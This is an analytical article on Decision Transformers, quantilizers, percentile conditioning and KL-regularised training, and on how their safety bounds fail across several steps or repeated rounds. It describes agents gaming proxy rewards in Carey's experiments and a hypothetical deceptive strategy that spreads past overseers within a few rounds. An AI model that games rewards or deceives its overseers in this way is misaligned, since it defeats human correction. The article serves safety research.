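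This uses less value estimation than Q-learning, because the values describe the average behaviour in the data, not the best possible behaviour. The junction is therefore worth 0.5 rather than 1. If a good first step usually led to later mistakes in the data, its advantage can be negative even though a better policy would benefit from it. RECAP reduces this problem by collecting new practice episodes and estimating the values again. It is less simple than the original approach, because its labels are only as good as the value network. DistAL and ROVE, the two robot-learning methods from 2026, use the same kind of label.

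Zheng, Shen and colleagues, in *Value-Guided Decision Transformer*, go furthest towards conventional reinforcement learning. They train a critic with the step-by-step updates of dynamic programming and use it in three ways. In training, they give exponentially more weight to recorded actions with a higher estimated advantage, and they add a term that pushes the policy towards actions with high estimated value. When the agent acts, the model proposes an action for each of several target returns and predicts a few steps ahead, and the critic picks the proposal with the highest total value.

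The user no longer has to guess the right target return, because the critic compares several at every step. The weighting and the critic's values should also help with luck and stitching, since they depend on expected returns and combine information across episodes. But the method now uses target returns to generate candidates for a search, and as with the Trust Guided Decision Transformer, the search can select candidates that the critic overestimates.

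## Conditioning on the top percentiles compared with quantilization

A rule that always picks the highest-scoring option can pick one whose score is wrong. A quantilizer reduces this risk by choosing at random among the high-scoring options instead of taking the top one. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute introduced it in 2016 as a safer design for agents whose utility function leaves out things that people care about. Conditioning a generative model on its top percentiles works nearly the same way. For a single decision with a known score, the two methods are identical, so the conditioned model has the quantilizer's safety guarantee. In tasks with several steps, the guarantee can fail even if the model has learned its training data perfectly.

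### How a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer needs a base distribution, a utility function and a fraction q between 0 and 1. The base distribution should contain behaviour that people already accept, such as the actions a person would take in the same situation. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top share q of the base distribution, and draws one action from that share. If $P(a)$ is an action's base probability, the quantilizer takes it with probability

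$$Q(a) = \begin{cases} P(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ ranks above the cutoff} \\ \text{the remaining probability} & \text{if the cutoff falls on } a \\ 0 & \text{if } a \text{ ranks below it.} \end{cases}$$

The middle line matters when the top share includes only part of an action's probability. In the four-answer example, the base model returns A, B, C and D with probabilities of 50, 30, 15 and 5%, and they score 1, 2, 3 and 4. A 10% quantilizer keeps all of D's probability and a third of C's, so it returns each half the time. A 20% quantilizer keeps all the probability of both, so it returns C 75% of the time and D 25%. At q = 100% the quantilizer is the base model, and at 5% or less it always returns D, as a full search would.

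In every case, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. This limits the damage from anything the utility function overlooks. Suppose each action has a hidden cost $c(a)$, which is never negative. Then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{P(a)}{q}\,c(a) \;=\; \frac{1}{q}\,\sum_a P(a)\,c(a),$$

so the expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. MIRI's *New paper*, the institute's announcement of Taylor's work, gives the figures as 10 times for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer.

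A quantilizer's bound on expected cost holds even if nobody knows the cost function. Suppose one in 10,000 of the base model's answers does 1,000 points of damage that the score doesn't measure. The base model then does 0.1 points of damage per answer on average. A 1% quantilizer does at most 10 on average, even if every harmful answer has a top score. A search that always returns the top-scoring answer could return a harmful one every time, doing 1,000 points of damage per answer.

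### Why no other rule does better under the same cap

Taylor also proved that a quantilizer is optimal under a particular constraint. Suppose a designer can't tell which actions have hidden costs, and therefore requires that every possible non-negative cost rise by at most a factor of 1/q. Because a cost could fall entirely on any single action $a$, the agent must keep each action's probability at or below $P(a)/q$.

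With these caps, the highest expected utility comes from giving the best action as much probability as its cap allows, then the next best, until the total reaches 100%. This is the quantilizer. In the example with a cap of five times the base probability, D can have at most 25% and C at most 75%. These add up to 100%, so the average score of 3.25 is the highest possible under that cap.

Best-of-n search has a similar limit. It can only return an answer that one of its n draws produced, so no answer can become more than n times as likely as it is under the base model. With five draws, it returns D 23% of the time and its average score is 2.87, somewhat worse than that of the 20% quantilizer, which has the same cap. By this measure, search over a handful of samples is no more dangerous than percentile conditioning. But the limit becomes meaningless when a search covers millions of candidates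 or constructs an answer the base model would never produce.

### Choosing q when the score may be wrong

Taylor gives another argument for quantilizing in *Another view of quantilizers*, written in 2016. It starts from a score $U$ that is supposed to estimate the true value $V$. Suppose that over the base distribution, the score overestimates the true value by at most $k$ on average. The overestimate is then a hidden cost like any other, and the quantilizer guarantees

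$$\mathbb{E}_Q[V] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_Q[U] - \frac{k}{q}.$$

Taylor lets an adversary choose the true values within this limit. The best defence is a quantilizer with a suitable q, or doing nothing if that quantilizer cannot guarantee a positive value.

Here is the guarantee for the four answers, with a small and a larger average error in the scores.

| q | Average score | Guaranteed value, k = 0.1 | Guaranteed value, k = 0.5 |
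|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.75 | 1.65 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 2.50 | 2.30 | 1.50 |
| 20% | 3.25 | 2.75 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 3.50 | 2.50 | −1.50 |
| 5% | 4.00 | 2.00 | −6.00 |

The best q is 20% for the small error and 50% for the larger one. The user can't choose between them without knowing the average size of errors that, by assumption, nobody has found. The visible score keeps improving as q falls, so it doesn't show when q is too low. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems with agents that are part of the world they reason about, objects to quantilization on these grounds. It describes q as a knob that seems to improve performance while raising the risk, until the agent fails, possibly without warning.

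### When the guarantee does not apply

The proof assumes that hidden effects are costs. Carey (2019) analyzed the case without this assumption in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* There, true performance is the sum of an explicit reward, which the agent knows, and an implicit reward, which it doesn't. The agent also has human demonstrations whose average implicit reward is at least $-k$, so a teacher may forget to mention a requirement but has to respect it on average when demonstrating the task.

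If the implicit reward of an action can be at most $c$, the quantilizer's guarantee becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\text{performance}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_Q[U] - \frac{k}{q} - \frac{1-q}{q}\,c.$$

The last term allows for hidden benefits that the quantilizer loses by discarding low-scoring actions. At q = 20%, every point of possible hidden benefit lowers the guarantee by four points. With a suitable q, the quantilizer still has the best guarantee available in this case.

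The result changes if hidden harm is limited and hidden benefit is not. Always taking the action with the highest explicit reward then loses at most the maximum harm, while copying the demonstrations loses at most $k$. One of these two has the best guarantee, depending on the numbers, and a quantilizer between them has a weaker guarantee.

If harm and benefit can both be unlimited, only exact imitation has any guarantee. Suppose D has a hidden loss of 10 points and A has a hidden gain of 1. The base model gives A ten times as often as D, so these effects cancel out in the demonstrations. A 20% quantilizer never gives A and gives D a quarter of the time, so it loses 2.5 points on average. If both hidden effects were a million times larger, the demonstrations would be just as good on average, but the quantilizer would lose an average of 2.5 million points.

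MIRI mentions a related weakness, that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. A base distribution of business decisions could be like this, with large hidden gains and losses that happen to balance. The assumption of hidden harms without hidden benefits is more plausible for a narrow task, such as summarising a document, where an unusual output is much more likely to do unforeseen harm than good.

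### Conditioning has the same cap

The 1/q cap does not depend on ranking actions by utility. It holds for conditioning on any event $E$ that has probability q under the base distribution:

$$P(a \mid E) \;=\; \frac{P(a, E)}{P(E)} \;\le\; \frac{P(a)}{q}.$$

The inequality holds because an action and an event together can't be more likely than the action alone. If 90% of the sentences in a training set carry the label "good", conditioning on that label can make a sentence at most about 11% more likely. In the four-answer example, a score of 1 has a base probability of 50%, and conditioning on exactly that score makes A twice as likely.

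That request satisfies the cap and still produces the worst answer, so a good decision also requires an event that selects high scores. If the event is "the score is at least t", each answer that scores t or more gets probability $P(a)/q$ and every other answer gets zero, which is the definition of the quantilizer. A model conditioned on the top 20% of the four answers is therefore a 20% quantilizer, and both the cost bound and the optimality result apply to it. When the cutoff falls within an answer, as with the top 10%, the event needs a random element that always accepts D and accepts C one time in three.

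The cap also depends on which distribution people trust. *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021) models language models such as GPT-3 as quantilizers whose q is the probability that a person would write the prompt, which is tiny for any prompt of normal length. Fifty tokens with a 10% chance each have a probability of $10^{-50}$, so the guarantee relative to human text in general is worthless. If the base distribution is instead human continuations of that particular prompt, an unfiltered sample has a q of one, but people then need a reason to trust those continuations. The cap also doesn't ensure that the output is useful, because a prompt needn't favour high-utility text.

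### Marks's proposal of a moving percentile

In *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, Sam Marks explicitly links agents like the Decision Transformer to quantilizers. Marks proposes training a generative model on human performances of a task, conditioning it on high reward, letting it act, and adding its own episodes to the training data, as in the Online Decision Transformer. This way, the agent can eventually outperform the people it learned from.

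Conditioning on a fixed reward that the user would be happy with gives something like a satisficer, an agent that aims for a good enough outcome. Choosing the target with a bias proportional to exp(reward) is much more aggressive, and Marks worries that it behaves like an optimiser. The preferred version sets the target at the 95th percentile of the rewards seen so far, so the target rises as the agent improves. Marks calls this an implementation of a quantilizer.

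Part of the argument for safety is that human data contain preferences that the reward leaves out. If the people in the recordings never knock over a vase, a model that imitates them is unlikely to do so, even if knocking one over doesn't lower the reward. Marks also expects a harmful new strategy to spread slowly because the model at first assigns it a low probability, so people would have time to give it negative feedback. Marks calls these arguments suggestive and proposes experiments to test them, but reports no results.

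Taken literally, the proposal conditions on getting the reward at the 95th percentile rather than on exceeding it. In the four-answer example, the 95th percentile is a score of 3, so the model always gives C, whereas a 5% quantilizer always gives D. With finer scores, the difference also affects safety. If a dataset has 1,000 equally common returns, each has a base probability of 0.1%, so conditioning on exactly one of them can make an output up to 1,000 times as likely, compared with 20 times for the top 5%. A network that treats neighbouring returns alike will probably fall between these two cases. Training with a label for "top 5%", or with Schmidhuber's "more than" command, would avoid the problem.

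Percentiles of return also differ from quantiles of expected utility when luck affects the return. In the earlier choice between a certain 0.9 and a one-in-ten chance of 1, a 5% quantilizer takes the certain 0.9, while a model conditioned on the top 5% of episodes takes the gamble. The gamble becomes only twice as likely as in the data, so in this case conditioning stays within the cap on how much more likely an action can become, but it doesn't achieve the highest expected utility possible under that cap.

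### The exponential tilt and KL-regularised training

Marks's aggressive option is the exponential tilt, which is also what a common way of training language models aims for. Developers often train a model to maximise a reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model, with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence as the measure of distance. In the notation used here, the objective is

$$J(\pi) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, P).$$

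Writing $P_\beta$ for the tilted distribution and $Z = \sum_y P(y)e^{\beta r(y)}$ for the constant that normalises it, one can rearrange this to

$$J(\pi) \;=\; \frac{1}{\beta}\log Z \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, P_\beta).$$

The first term doesn't depend on the model being trained. The divergence in the second term is zero when $\pi$ equals $P_\beta$ and positive otherwise, so the tilt is the unique optimum.

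*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this result as an update of the original model, with the reward as new evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves it for an agent's whole trajectories. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) explains that a larger penalty means a smaller $\beta$ and a smaller update. The result describes the ideal solution of the training objective. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the algorithms developers use only approximate that objective, whether the reward comes from human preferences or from checking whether answers are correct.

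The tilt multiplies an output's probability by $e^{\beta r(y)}/Z$, which has no 1/q cap and can be very large if one score is far above the rest. Suppose one output in a million scores 20 and all others score 0. At $\beta = 1$, the tilt gives that output a probability of 99.8%, nearly a million times its base probability. A 1% quantilizer gives it at most 0.01%. If the score of 20 is an error, the tilted model still produces that output almost every time.

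Bounded scores cap how much the tilt can raise any output's probability. When every score lies between 0 and 1, the tilt can multiply a probability by at most $e^{\beta}$, which is about 20 at $\beta = 3$. Even then, the tilt needs a larger maximum increase than the quantilizer to reach a given average score. In the four-answer example, a tilt with the quantilizer's average of 3.25 gives D a probability of 49%, or 9.8 times its base probability, compared with five times for the quantilizer. The earlier comparison favoured the tilt because it used KL divergence, which averages the changes over all outputs. The quantilizer's cap limits the increase for every single output, so a designer who fears rare disasters has reason to prefer it.

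The penalty's practical benefit is less clear. *Conditioning Predictive Models* cites a finding that, at the same distance from the original model, training with an explicit KL penalty gives a higher measured reward than stopping training early, but no higher true reward. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes cases in which the true reward first rises and then falls as a method optimizes the measured reward more strongly.

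### Why the cap fails over several steps

A return-conditioned policy reapplies its condition at each step. A Decision Transformer, for example, computes a new return-to-go after every action and generates the next action conditioned on it. In a random environment, this can exceed the 1/q cap. The following example is an original calculation, not a published result.

An episode starts with a choice between action A, which the people in the data take 10% of the time, and another action that never leads to success. After A, chance decides what happens. Half the time the agent succeeds whatever it does next. The other half of the time it lands in a state U, where only action C succeeds, and people take C there 10% of the time. The base probability of success is

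$$0.1 \times (0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1) = 5.5\%,$$

so conditioning on success should make no course of events more than 1/0.055, or about 18, times as likely.

A model conditioned on success always takes A, because every successful episode starts with A. If it lands in U, it always takes C, because every successful episode that passed through U took C from there. The sequence A, U, C made up 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5% of the original episodes. It makes up 1 × 0.5 × 1 = 50% of the conditioned model's episodes, which is 100 times as much.

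If C has a hidden cost of 1,000 points, the people in the data lose an average of 5 points per episode. Under the cap, the loss would be at most 91 points, but the conditioned model loses 500.

#### Where the extra factor comes from

The successful episodes in the data obey the cap. Among them, the sequence A, U, C has a share of 0.5/5.5 = 9.1%, about 18 times its base probability. Most of them never reached U, because landing there usually led to failure. But the model can only choose its actions, and the environment still sends it to U half the time, so it has to use C far more often than the successful people did.

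The same thing can be seen in the probabilities. Let $h_t$ be everything that has happened up to step t, including the current state. By Bayes' rule, conditioning changes the combined probability of the actions in an episode by the factor

$$\prod_t \frac{P(a_t \mid h_t, E)}{P(a_t \mid h_t)} \;=\; \prod_t \frac{P(E \mid h_t, a_t)}{P(E \mid h_t)}.$$

In a deterministic environment, the action determines the next state, so $P(E \mid h_t, a_t)$ equals $P(E \mid h_{t+1})$. Each numerator then cancels the denominator of the next step, leaving the probability of success at the end of the episode divided by q, the probability at the start. Since the final probability is at most 1, the product is at most 1/q.

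When chance is involved, the terms no longer cancel. The probability of success is 55% after action A, but only 10% after landing in U. This leaves an extra factor of 0.55/0.1 = 5.5, which accounts for the difference between the cap of 18 and the actual value of 100. The factor is large when the agent has had bad luck, because it then needs rarer behaviour to reach the same target. Each further setback can add another factor, so the total may grow with the length of the task.

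#### Quantilizing whole policies

Choosing a policy for the whole episode at the start keeps the cap. Suppose the data come from 100 people with fixed habits. Ninety begin with the useless action, nine take A but would not take C in U, and one takes A and would take C in U. A quantilizer can rank these people by their expected rate of success, pick one from the top 5.5%, and copy that person throughout the episode.

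| Method | Success rate | Share of episodes with A, U, C | Compared with base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating everyone | 5.5% | 0.5% | 1 time |
| Copying one person from the top 5.5% | 59% | 9.1% | 18 times |
| Conditioning on success at each step | 100% | 50% | 100 times |

The conditioned model succeeds more often because it isn't held to the cap. It acts exactly like the one person who takes both A and C, which makes it a 1% quantilizer over people, even though the user conditioned on an event with a probability of 5.5%. A user who wanted a cap of 18 would have to accept a success rate of 59%.

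This solution is harder to apply to real data, since recordings often don't show which policy produced them or what it would have done in other circumstances. Carey also defines quantilization over policies for tasks with several steps, but the experiments filter recorded episodes by their scores. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyses an agent that chooses at random among policies that lead to high-reward states, in environments where some observed rewards are false. The paper's guarantee weakens when the agent can't collect reward by staying in one place, because the agent then spends most of its time travelling between high-reward states.

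Separate decisions can cause a similar problem even without randomness in the environment. Suppose two medicines are harmful only together, and an assistant's base distribution recommends each independently 1% of the time, so it recommends both once in 10,000 cases. A 10% quantilizer that makes each recommendation separately can raise each probability to 10%, which makes the harmful combination 100 times as likely. If the harms from each recommendation just added up, the total could rise only tenfold. Quantilizing the pair as one decision would restore that tenfold limit, but for a long series of decisions this means ranking whole series, which quickly becomes impractical. MIRI lists repeated games among the situations in which ordinary quantilizers do badly.

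### Percentiles of the model's own output

Marks's agent learns from its own episodes, which changes the distribution that the percentile refers to. If the agent imitates the top 5% of the human data, no behaviour becomes more than 20 times as likely as in that data. If it then imitates the top 5% of its own output, a behaviour can become up to 20 × 20 = 400 times as likely as in the human data. After $n$ rounds of imitating the top fraction $q$, the limit is $1/q^n$.

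In the example with four answers, the effect of repeated quantilization compounds quickly. Keeping the top half of the base model's output raises the probability of D from 5% to 10%. Keeping the top half of that output raises it to 20%, and three more rounds raise it to 40%, 80% and 100%. Each round is a mild 50% quantilizer, but after five rounds the model always outputs D, as a full search would.

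Repeated conditioning could make a harmful strategy common within a few rounds, whereas Marks hopes it would take many. Suppose a deceptive strategy makes up one in a million human episodes and always has a top score. If each round conditions on the top 5% of the previous round's episodes, the strategy's share rises to 0.002%, 0.04%, 0.8% and 16%, and then to 100% in the fifth round. People who inspect thousands of episodes per round could notice it in the third, when it is below 1%, but they would have only one more round before it made up every episode. A practical system that adds new episodes gradually to a large store of old ones would change more slowly.

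*Safety considerations for online generative modeling* suggests limiting the drift by always taking a fixed share of the data, perhaps 50%, from people. If each round's data are half human and half the agent's latest output, the limit grows about tenfold per round instead of twentyfold, and the strategy in the example would take over in the sixth round instead of the fifth. Always setting the cutoff from the human data alone would keep the limit at 20, but the agent would stop improving after the first round.

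A quantilizer may also lose its cap by building or modifying another agent. MIRI argues that a quantilizer is less likely than a satisficer to hand its decisions to a maximiser, provided that doing so is very unlikely under the base distribution. The cap supports this for a single decision, since quantilizing can make that step at most 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. However, *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to preserve the quantilization algorithm when it improves itself or builds a successor.

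### Percentile behaviour cloning as a trained quantilizer

The simplest way to approximate a quantilizer is percentile behaviour cloning, which is filtered behaviour cloning with a percentage as the cutoff. It is easy to build, but the theory of quantilizers doesn't fully cover it. *Quantilization*, a reference page last edited in 2024, describes the quantilizer itself as more of a theoretical tool than a design one could build.

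Carey gives two reasons why the cap can fail. The training data are only a sample from the base distribution, and the network only approximates the part that it imitates. In theory, an action that people never take has zero probability, but a network may give it a small positive probability. Carey proves that the possible loss is unlimited for any strategy that sometimes takes such actions. Networks that average continuous actions, as the Decision Transformer does, are particularly prone to this problem.

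#### Carey's experiments

Carey tested the method on three simulated tasks with a proxy score that differs from true performance.

- **Mountain Car.** A car has to get out of a valley as fast as possible. The proxy rewards it for being far to the right, and an agent trained on the proxy stays on the right-hand hill instead of crossing the finish line. The experimenter recorded 901 demonstrations by hand.
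- **Hopper.** A one-legged robot has to move forward without falling. The proxy is its average forward lean at the ankle, and the trained agent leans forward and falls over. Two people recorded 3,835 demonstrations in about four hours.
- **Video Pinball.** The proxy is the game's own score. True performance subtracts a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it scores indefinitely, and the trained agent does exactly this. The data are 380 recorded human games.

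The quantilizers, with q from 50% down to 1%, had higher true performance than the reinforcement learning agent on all three tasks. This was a fairly easy comparison, because each proxy had a known exploit that the agent found. Plain imitation of all the demonstrations also avoids such exploits, and only the 1% quantilizer on Hopper clearly beat it. Larger values of q brought no substantial gain on Hopper, and on Mountain Car and Video Pinball the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

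The theory had predicted a different order. Only Video Pinball has a guarantee, because it is the only task where the hidden part of the reward is never positive. But in the experiment, stricter filtering didn't clearly raise even the game score it selected for. One likely reason is that the top 1% of 380 games is about four games, hardly enough to train a network that plays from images. The pinball result therefore tests how well a network learns from a few examples more than it tests the cost bound. On Hopper, the top 1% contains about 38 episodes, and the people who leaned forward more also tended to perform better, so the proxy selected good demonstrations.

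#### The comparison with Decision Transformer

In 2021, Chen and colleagues used percentile behaviour cloning to test whether the Decision Transformer does more than imitate the best part of its data. They ranked the data by episode return and trained on the top 10, 25, 40 or 100%. The robot averages below cover the eight medium and medium-replay datasets for HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker and Reacher.

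| Test | Decision Transformer | Top 10% | Top 25% | Top 40% | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot control, average | 56.1 | 56.7 | 52.7 | 49.4 | 39.5 |
| Breakout | 267.5 | 28.5 | 73.5 | 108.2 | 138.9 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 2.5 | 13.3 | 72.7 | 85.2 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 6.6 | 16.0 | 11.8 | 17.3 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

On robot control, imitating the top 10% did as well as the Decision Transformer. (The paper gives the Decision Transformer's average as 56.1, but its eight listed scores average 54.9, which would put it slightly further behind.) Omori and colleagues later also found a tie on similar tasks. Filtering helped more when the data were mixed. On the mixed medium-replay data for Hopper, imitating only the top 10% instead of all the data raised the score from 27.6 to 70.6. On the medium data for HalfCheetah, which come from a single policy, filtering made almost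 no difference.

On Breakout and Pong, each stricter filter lowered the score, probably because a tenth of the already scarce Atari data was too little to learn the games from. The Decision Transformer could train on all the data and still be conditioned on a high return. A theoretical quantilizer avoids this problem because it has the exact base distribution and loses nothing by discarding most of it. Lowering q in a trained quantilizer weakens the safety guarantee and also leaves less data to learn from.

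Chen and colleagues add that percentile behaviour cloning isn't a realistic method for offline learning, since finding the best percentage requires trying the resulting policies in the environment. Choosing a quantilizer's percentage this way would also ignore hidden costs, because the trials would show only which percentage gives the highest measured return. The robot and Atari tasks score agents on the same reward that the filter uses, so they show how useful percentile conditioning is but don't test whether it prevents the harm that quantilizers were designed to limit.

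## Asking for a return higher than any in the training data

A return-conditioned policy takes a target return as input, so a user can enter one higher than any recorded episode reached. A percentile cut, by contrast, can only select behaviour that the base distribution already contains. Users have good reason to try higher targets, because a fixed dataset often contains no expert behaviour and they want to do better than the data. Chen and colleagues set their targets for Qbert and Seaquest at about five times the highest return in the Atari data. They based most of their robot targets on expert performance, even for datasets that contained no expert behaviour.

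### Why the request has no right answer

As with the request for a score of 5 in the four-answer example, Bayes' rule gives 0/0 when the data never contain the requested return. The training loss doesn't determine the output either, because it adds up errors on recorded examples and none of them has this return as an input. Two networks can therefore fit the data equally well and respond to the request completely differently.

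Suppose a robot ran at 1, 2 and 3 metres per second in its recordings and earned returns of 10, 20 and 30. Two networks learn to output a speed for a requested return, and both fit these data exactly. One divides the return by ten, so it outputs 6 when the user asks for 60. The other does the same up to 30 but outputs 3 for any higher return. The first does better if the robot can run at 6 metres per second and worse if it falls over at that speed, and the recordings contain no evidence either way. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that a target far above the data requires extrapolation, and that the training objective does not constrain the result.

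Brandfonbrener and colleagues have a second theorem, about finite data, that shows how the guarantee disappears. It compares the policy $\pi_f$ that perfect training would produce with the policy $\hat\pi_f$ that a network actually learned:

$$J(\hat\pi_f) \;\ge\; J(\pi_f) \;-\; \frac{H^2\,C_f\,\sqrt{2L}}{\alpha_f}.$$

Here $L$ is the network's expected error in predicting the recorded actions, $H$ is the number of steps, and $C_f$ is the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the ideal policy visits a state to how often that state appears in the data. $\alpha_f$ is the lowest probability of the requested return in any state. As $\alpha_f$ approaches zero, the bound on the shortfall grows without limit.

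Rare returns are a problem for the same reason. If a return is ten times rarer, the shortfall can be ten times larger. The part of the error that comes from limited data shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of episodes, so restoring the guarantee takes 10,000 times as many episodes. These are worst-case figures, and a network that generalises well can do much better.

### Levelling off, collapsing or improving

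In *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022) tested what networks do when asked for a return higher than any in the training data. They compared the Decision Transformer with RvS, a small network that Emmons and colleagues introduced in 2021. RvS doesn't take earlier steps as input, only the current state and the average reward per step still to be earned.

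On the Walker robot, RvS's return tracked the target until the target neared the highest return in the data. Beyond that point, its performance held up on the medium and medium-expert datasets but fell quickly on the medium-replay dataset, where most episodes have low returns. The Decision Transformer's performance levelled off on all three datasets.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, ran RvS with three fixed targets. In this table, 0% is the return of a random policy and 100% is that of an expert.

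| Dataset | Target at 70% | Target at 90% | Target at 110% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 43.1 | 36.8 | 25.5 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 15.2 | 9.6 | 5.2 |
| Walker, medium | 70.9 | 72.3 | 68.8 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 41.2 | 47.3 | 26.6 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 65.1 | 69.2 | 106.2 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 65.0 | 96.2 | 106.5 |

Each increase in the requested return lowered the score on the HalfCheetah datasets without experts, but the highest request worked best on the medium-expert datasets. Those datasets contain expert episodes, so a target of 110% is only slightly beyond the data, while a target of 70% probably falls in a gap between the medium and expert returns. A user who knows only the expert's score therefore can't tell which target is safe.

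Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference between the two networks to how they take in the return. The Decision Transformer receives the return and the state as separate tokens, and its attention mechanism can give the return little weight. RvS combines them into one input, so an extreme return affects everything the network computes. Nguyen and colleagues tested this explanation by joining the return and the state into a single token in an otherwise unchanged Decision Transformer. This version followed the target return closely but failed quickly once the target exceeded the returns in the training data. The original model is apparently reliable partly because its attention mechanism can give the target little weight.

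A model that levels off also has no way to discover a better action. *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) uses the term state-level extrapolation for finding the best action in a state without being limited to the recorded ones. In a simple experiment on a single state, the Decision Transformer did this poorly, and the paper concludes that it needs a Q-function, which estimates the value of each action. This fits the 2021 results on HalfCheetah, where Chen and colleagues asked for about half the expert's return. On the medium data, their model scored 42.6, slightly less than the 43.1 of plain imitation.

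Improvement is most likely when the relation between behaviour and return continues smoothly past the data, as it would for a robot that can still run faster. It can also happen when the data contain the parts of a better solution. In Chen and colleagues' graph task, 15.8% of the paths the model generated were not segments of any recorded walk, so the model had combined parts of different walks.

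#### The Seaquest result

Chen and colleagues' main evidence of extrapolation comes from Seaquest, where the Decision Transformer earned more than the highest return in its data. Their own figures make this hard to interpret. The target return of 1,450 was about five times the dataset's maximum, which implies a maximum near 290. The Decision Transformer averaged 1,129 points, but plain imitation, which has no return input, also exceeded the implied maximum, with an average of 969. On Qbert, where the implied maximum is 500, imitation averaged 2,464 points and the Decision Transformer averaged 2,216.

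A model that copies its data should not average three to five times the score of the best recorded episode. The most likely explanation is that the two scores are in different units, since Atari learning systems commonly limit each stored reward to one point, while published scores count the game's full points. Until someone checks this, the Seaquest result is weak evidence that a high target made the model exceed its data.

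### How closely achieved returns follow requests

Chen and colleagues varied the target return over a wide range and found that requested and achieved returns were highly correlated on every task. On Pong, HalfCheetah and Walker, the two matched almost perfectly.

Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, got a much less favourable result. They requested returns across the whole D4RL range in steps of 100, ran 30 episodes for each, and measured the root mean square difference between the requested and achieved scores. This error averaged 21 points for the Decision Transformer, on a scale where an expert scores 100. On HalfCheetah, the achieved score hardly changed with the requested one.

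The disagreement about HalfCheetah may be smaller than it looks. The Decision Transformer scores 36.6 on the medium-replay data. If the targets are evenly spaced from 0 to 100, a policy that matched every target up to 36.6 and then levelled off would have an error of 29, and one that always scored 36.6 would have an error of 32. Yang and Zhang measured 31. Most of that error comes from targets the model can't reach, so it barely distinguishes a model that follows the target from one that ignores it. On the medium data, the two calculated errors are 25 and 30, and the measured error of 29 suggests that the model ignored the target.

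The following averages cover the nine D4RL datasets for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker. QCS, like QT, adds estimated action values to training. Q-ALIGN DT is Yang and Zhang's own method.

| Method | Score with a high target | Difference between requested and achieved scores |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 76.2 | 21.4 |
| QT | 89.8 | 34.2 |
| QCS | 90.3 | 32.8 |
| Q-ALIGN DT | 95.2 | 9.0 |

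QT and QCS score higher than the Decision Transformer but match the requested return less closely. Yang and Zhang explain that training in both methods pushes the policy towards the most valuable action whatever the target, so a user who asks for a low return gets a high one. This is a problem for someone who wants a robot to walk slowly or who relies on a moderate target for safety, but not for someone who only wants the highest return.

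### Leaving the data midway

A run can start with a reachable target and still arrive at a combination of return-to-go and remaining steps that never appears in the training data. Suppose an episode has ten steps, each worth at most one point, and the user asks for 10, which some recorded episodes earned. The agent earns a point on each of the first three steps and nothing on the fourth. Its return-to-go is now 7 with six steps left. No recorded episode had that combination, because six steps can earn at most six points, so even if the agent makes no further mistakes, it will finish one point short.

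In RvS, one early mistake moves the input further and further from the training data, because the input is the remaining return divided by the remaining steps. After the slip, it is 7/6, or 1.17 points per step. If the agent earns a point on every later step, the input rises to 1.2, 1.25, 1.33 and 1.5, and on the last step it is 2, twice the possible reward. An excessive target has a similar effect on the Decision Transformer. If the user asks for five times the highest recorded return, four times that return still remains at the end of an episode that equals the record.

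Unusual states and actions in the history can also take a run outside the training data. *Trust Guided Decision Transformer* measures this with a separate network trained on the offline data to predict the next state. During the Decision Transformer's runs on a maze task, the network's error stayed above the level that covers 95% of held-out recordings for long stretches.

The method's reliability filter gives the policy the last 1, 5, 10 or 20 steps of history and rejects any history length whose recent prediction error exceeds a threshold. The critic then chooses among the remaining proposals. With the filter, the longest stretch of high error was about one-eighth as long as when the critic chose alone, and the return was higher. Cutting the history to one step whenever the error was high worked less well.

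This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of an unreachable return-to-go. The filter doesn't fix an unreachable return-to-go, because every candidate receives the same current value, however short its history. In the ten-step example, all four candidates would still be conditioned on getting 7 points in six steps.

### High returns that the data almost never contain

A return can be possible under the behaviour policy but too unlikely to appear in any realistic dataset. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show this with a deterministic task of $H$ steps. The first action leads to a good branch or a poor one, and the behaviour policy chooses each half the time. In the good branch, one action gives a reward of 1 per step, but the behaviour policy takes it only 10% of the time. In the poor branch, one action gives a reward of 0.5 per step, and the behaviour policy takes it half the time. In both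 branches, taking the other action means no further reward.

With $H = 20$, suppose the user asks for 5 points. Earning them in the good branch takes five rewarded actions in a row, which has a 1 in 100,000 chance. In the poor branch it takes ten in a row, which has about a 1 in 1,000 chance. Most recorded episodes with 5 points therefore come from the poor branch, so the conditioned policy goes there too. The same happens for every whole number of points from 1 to 9.

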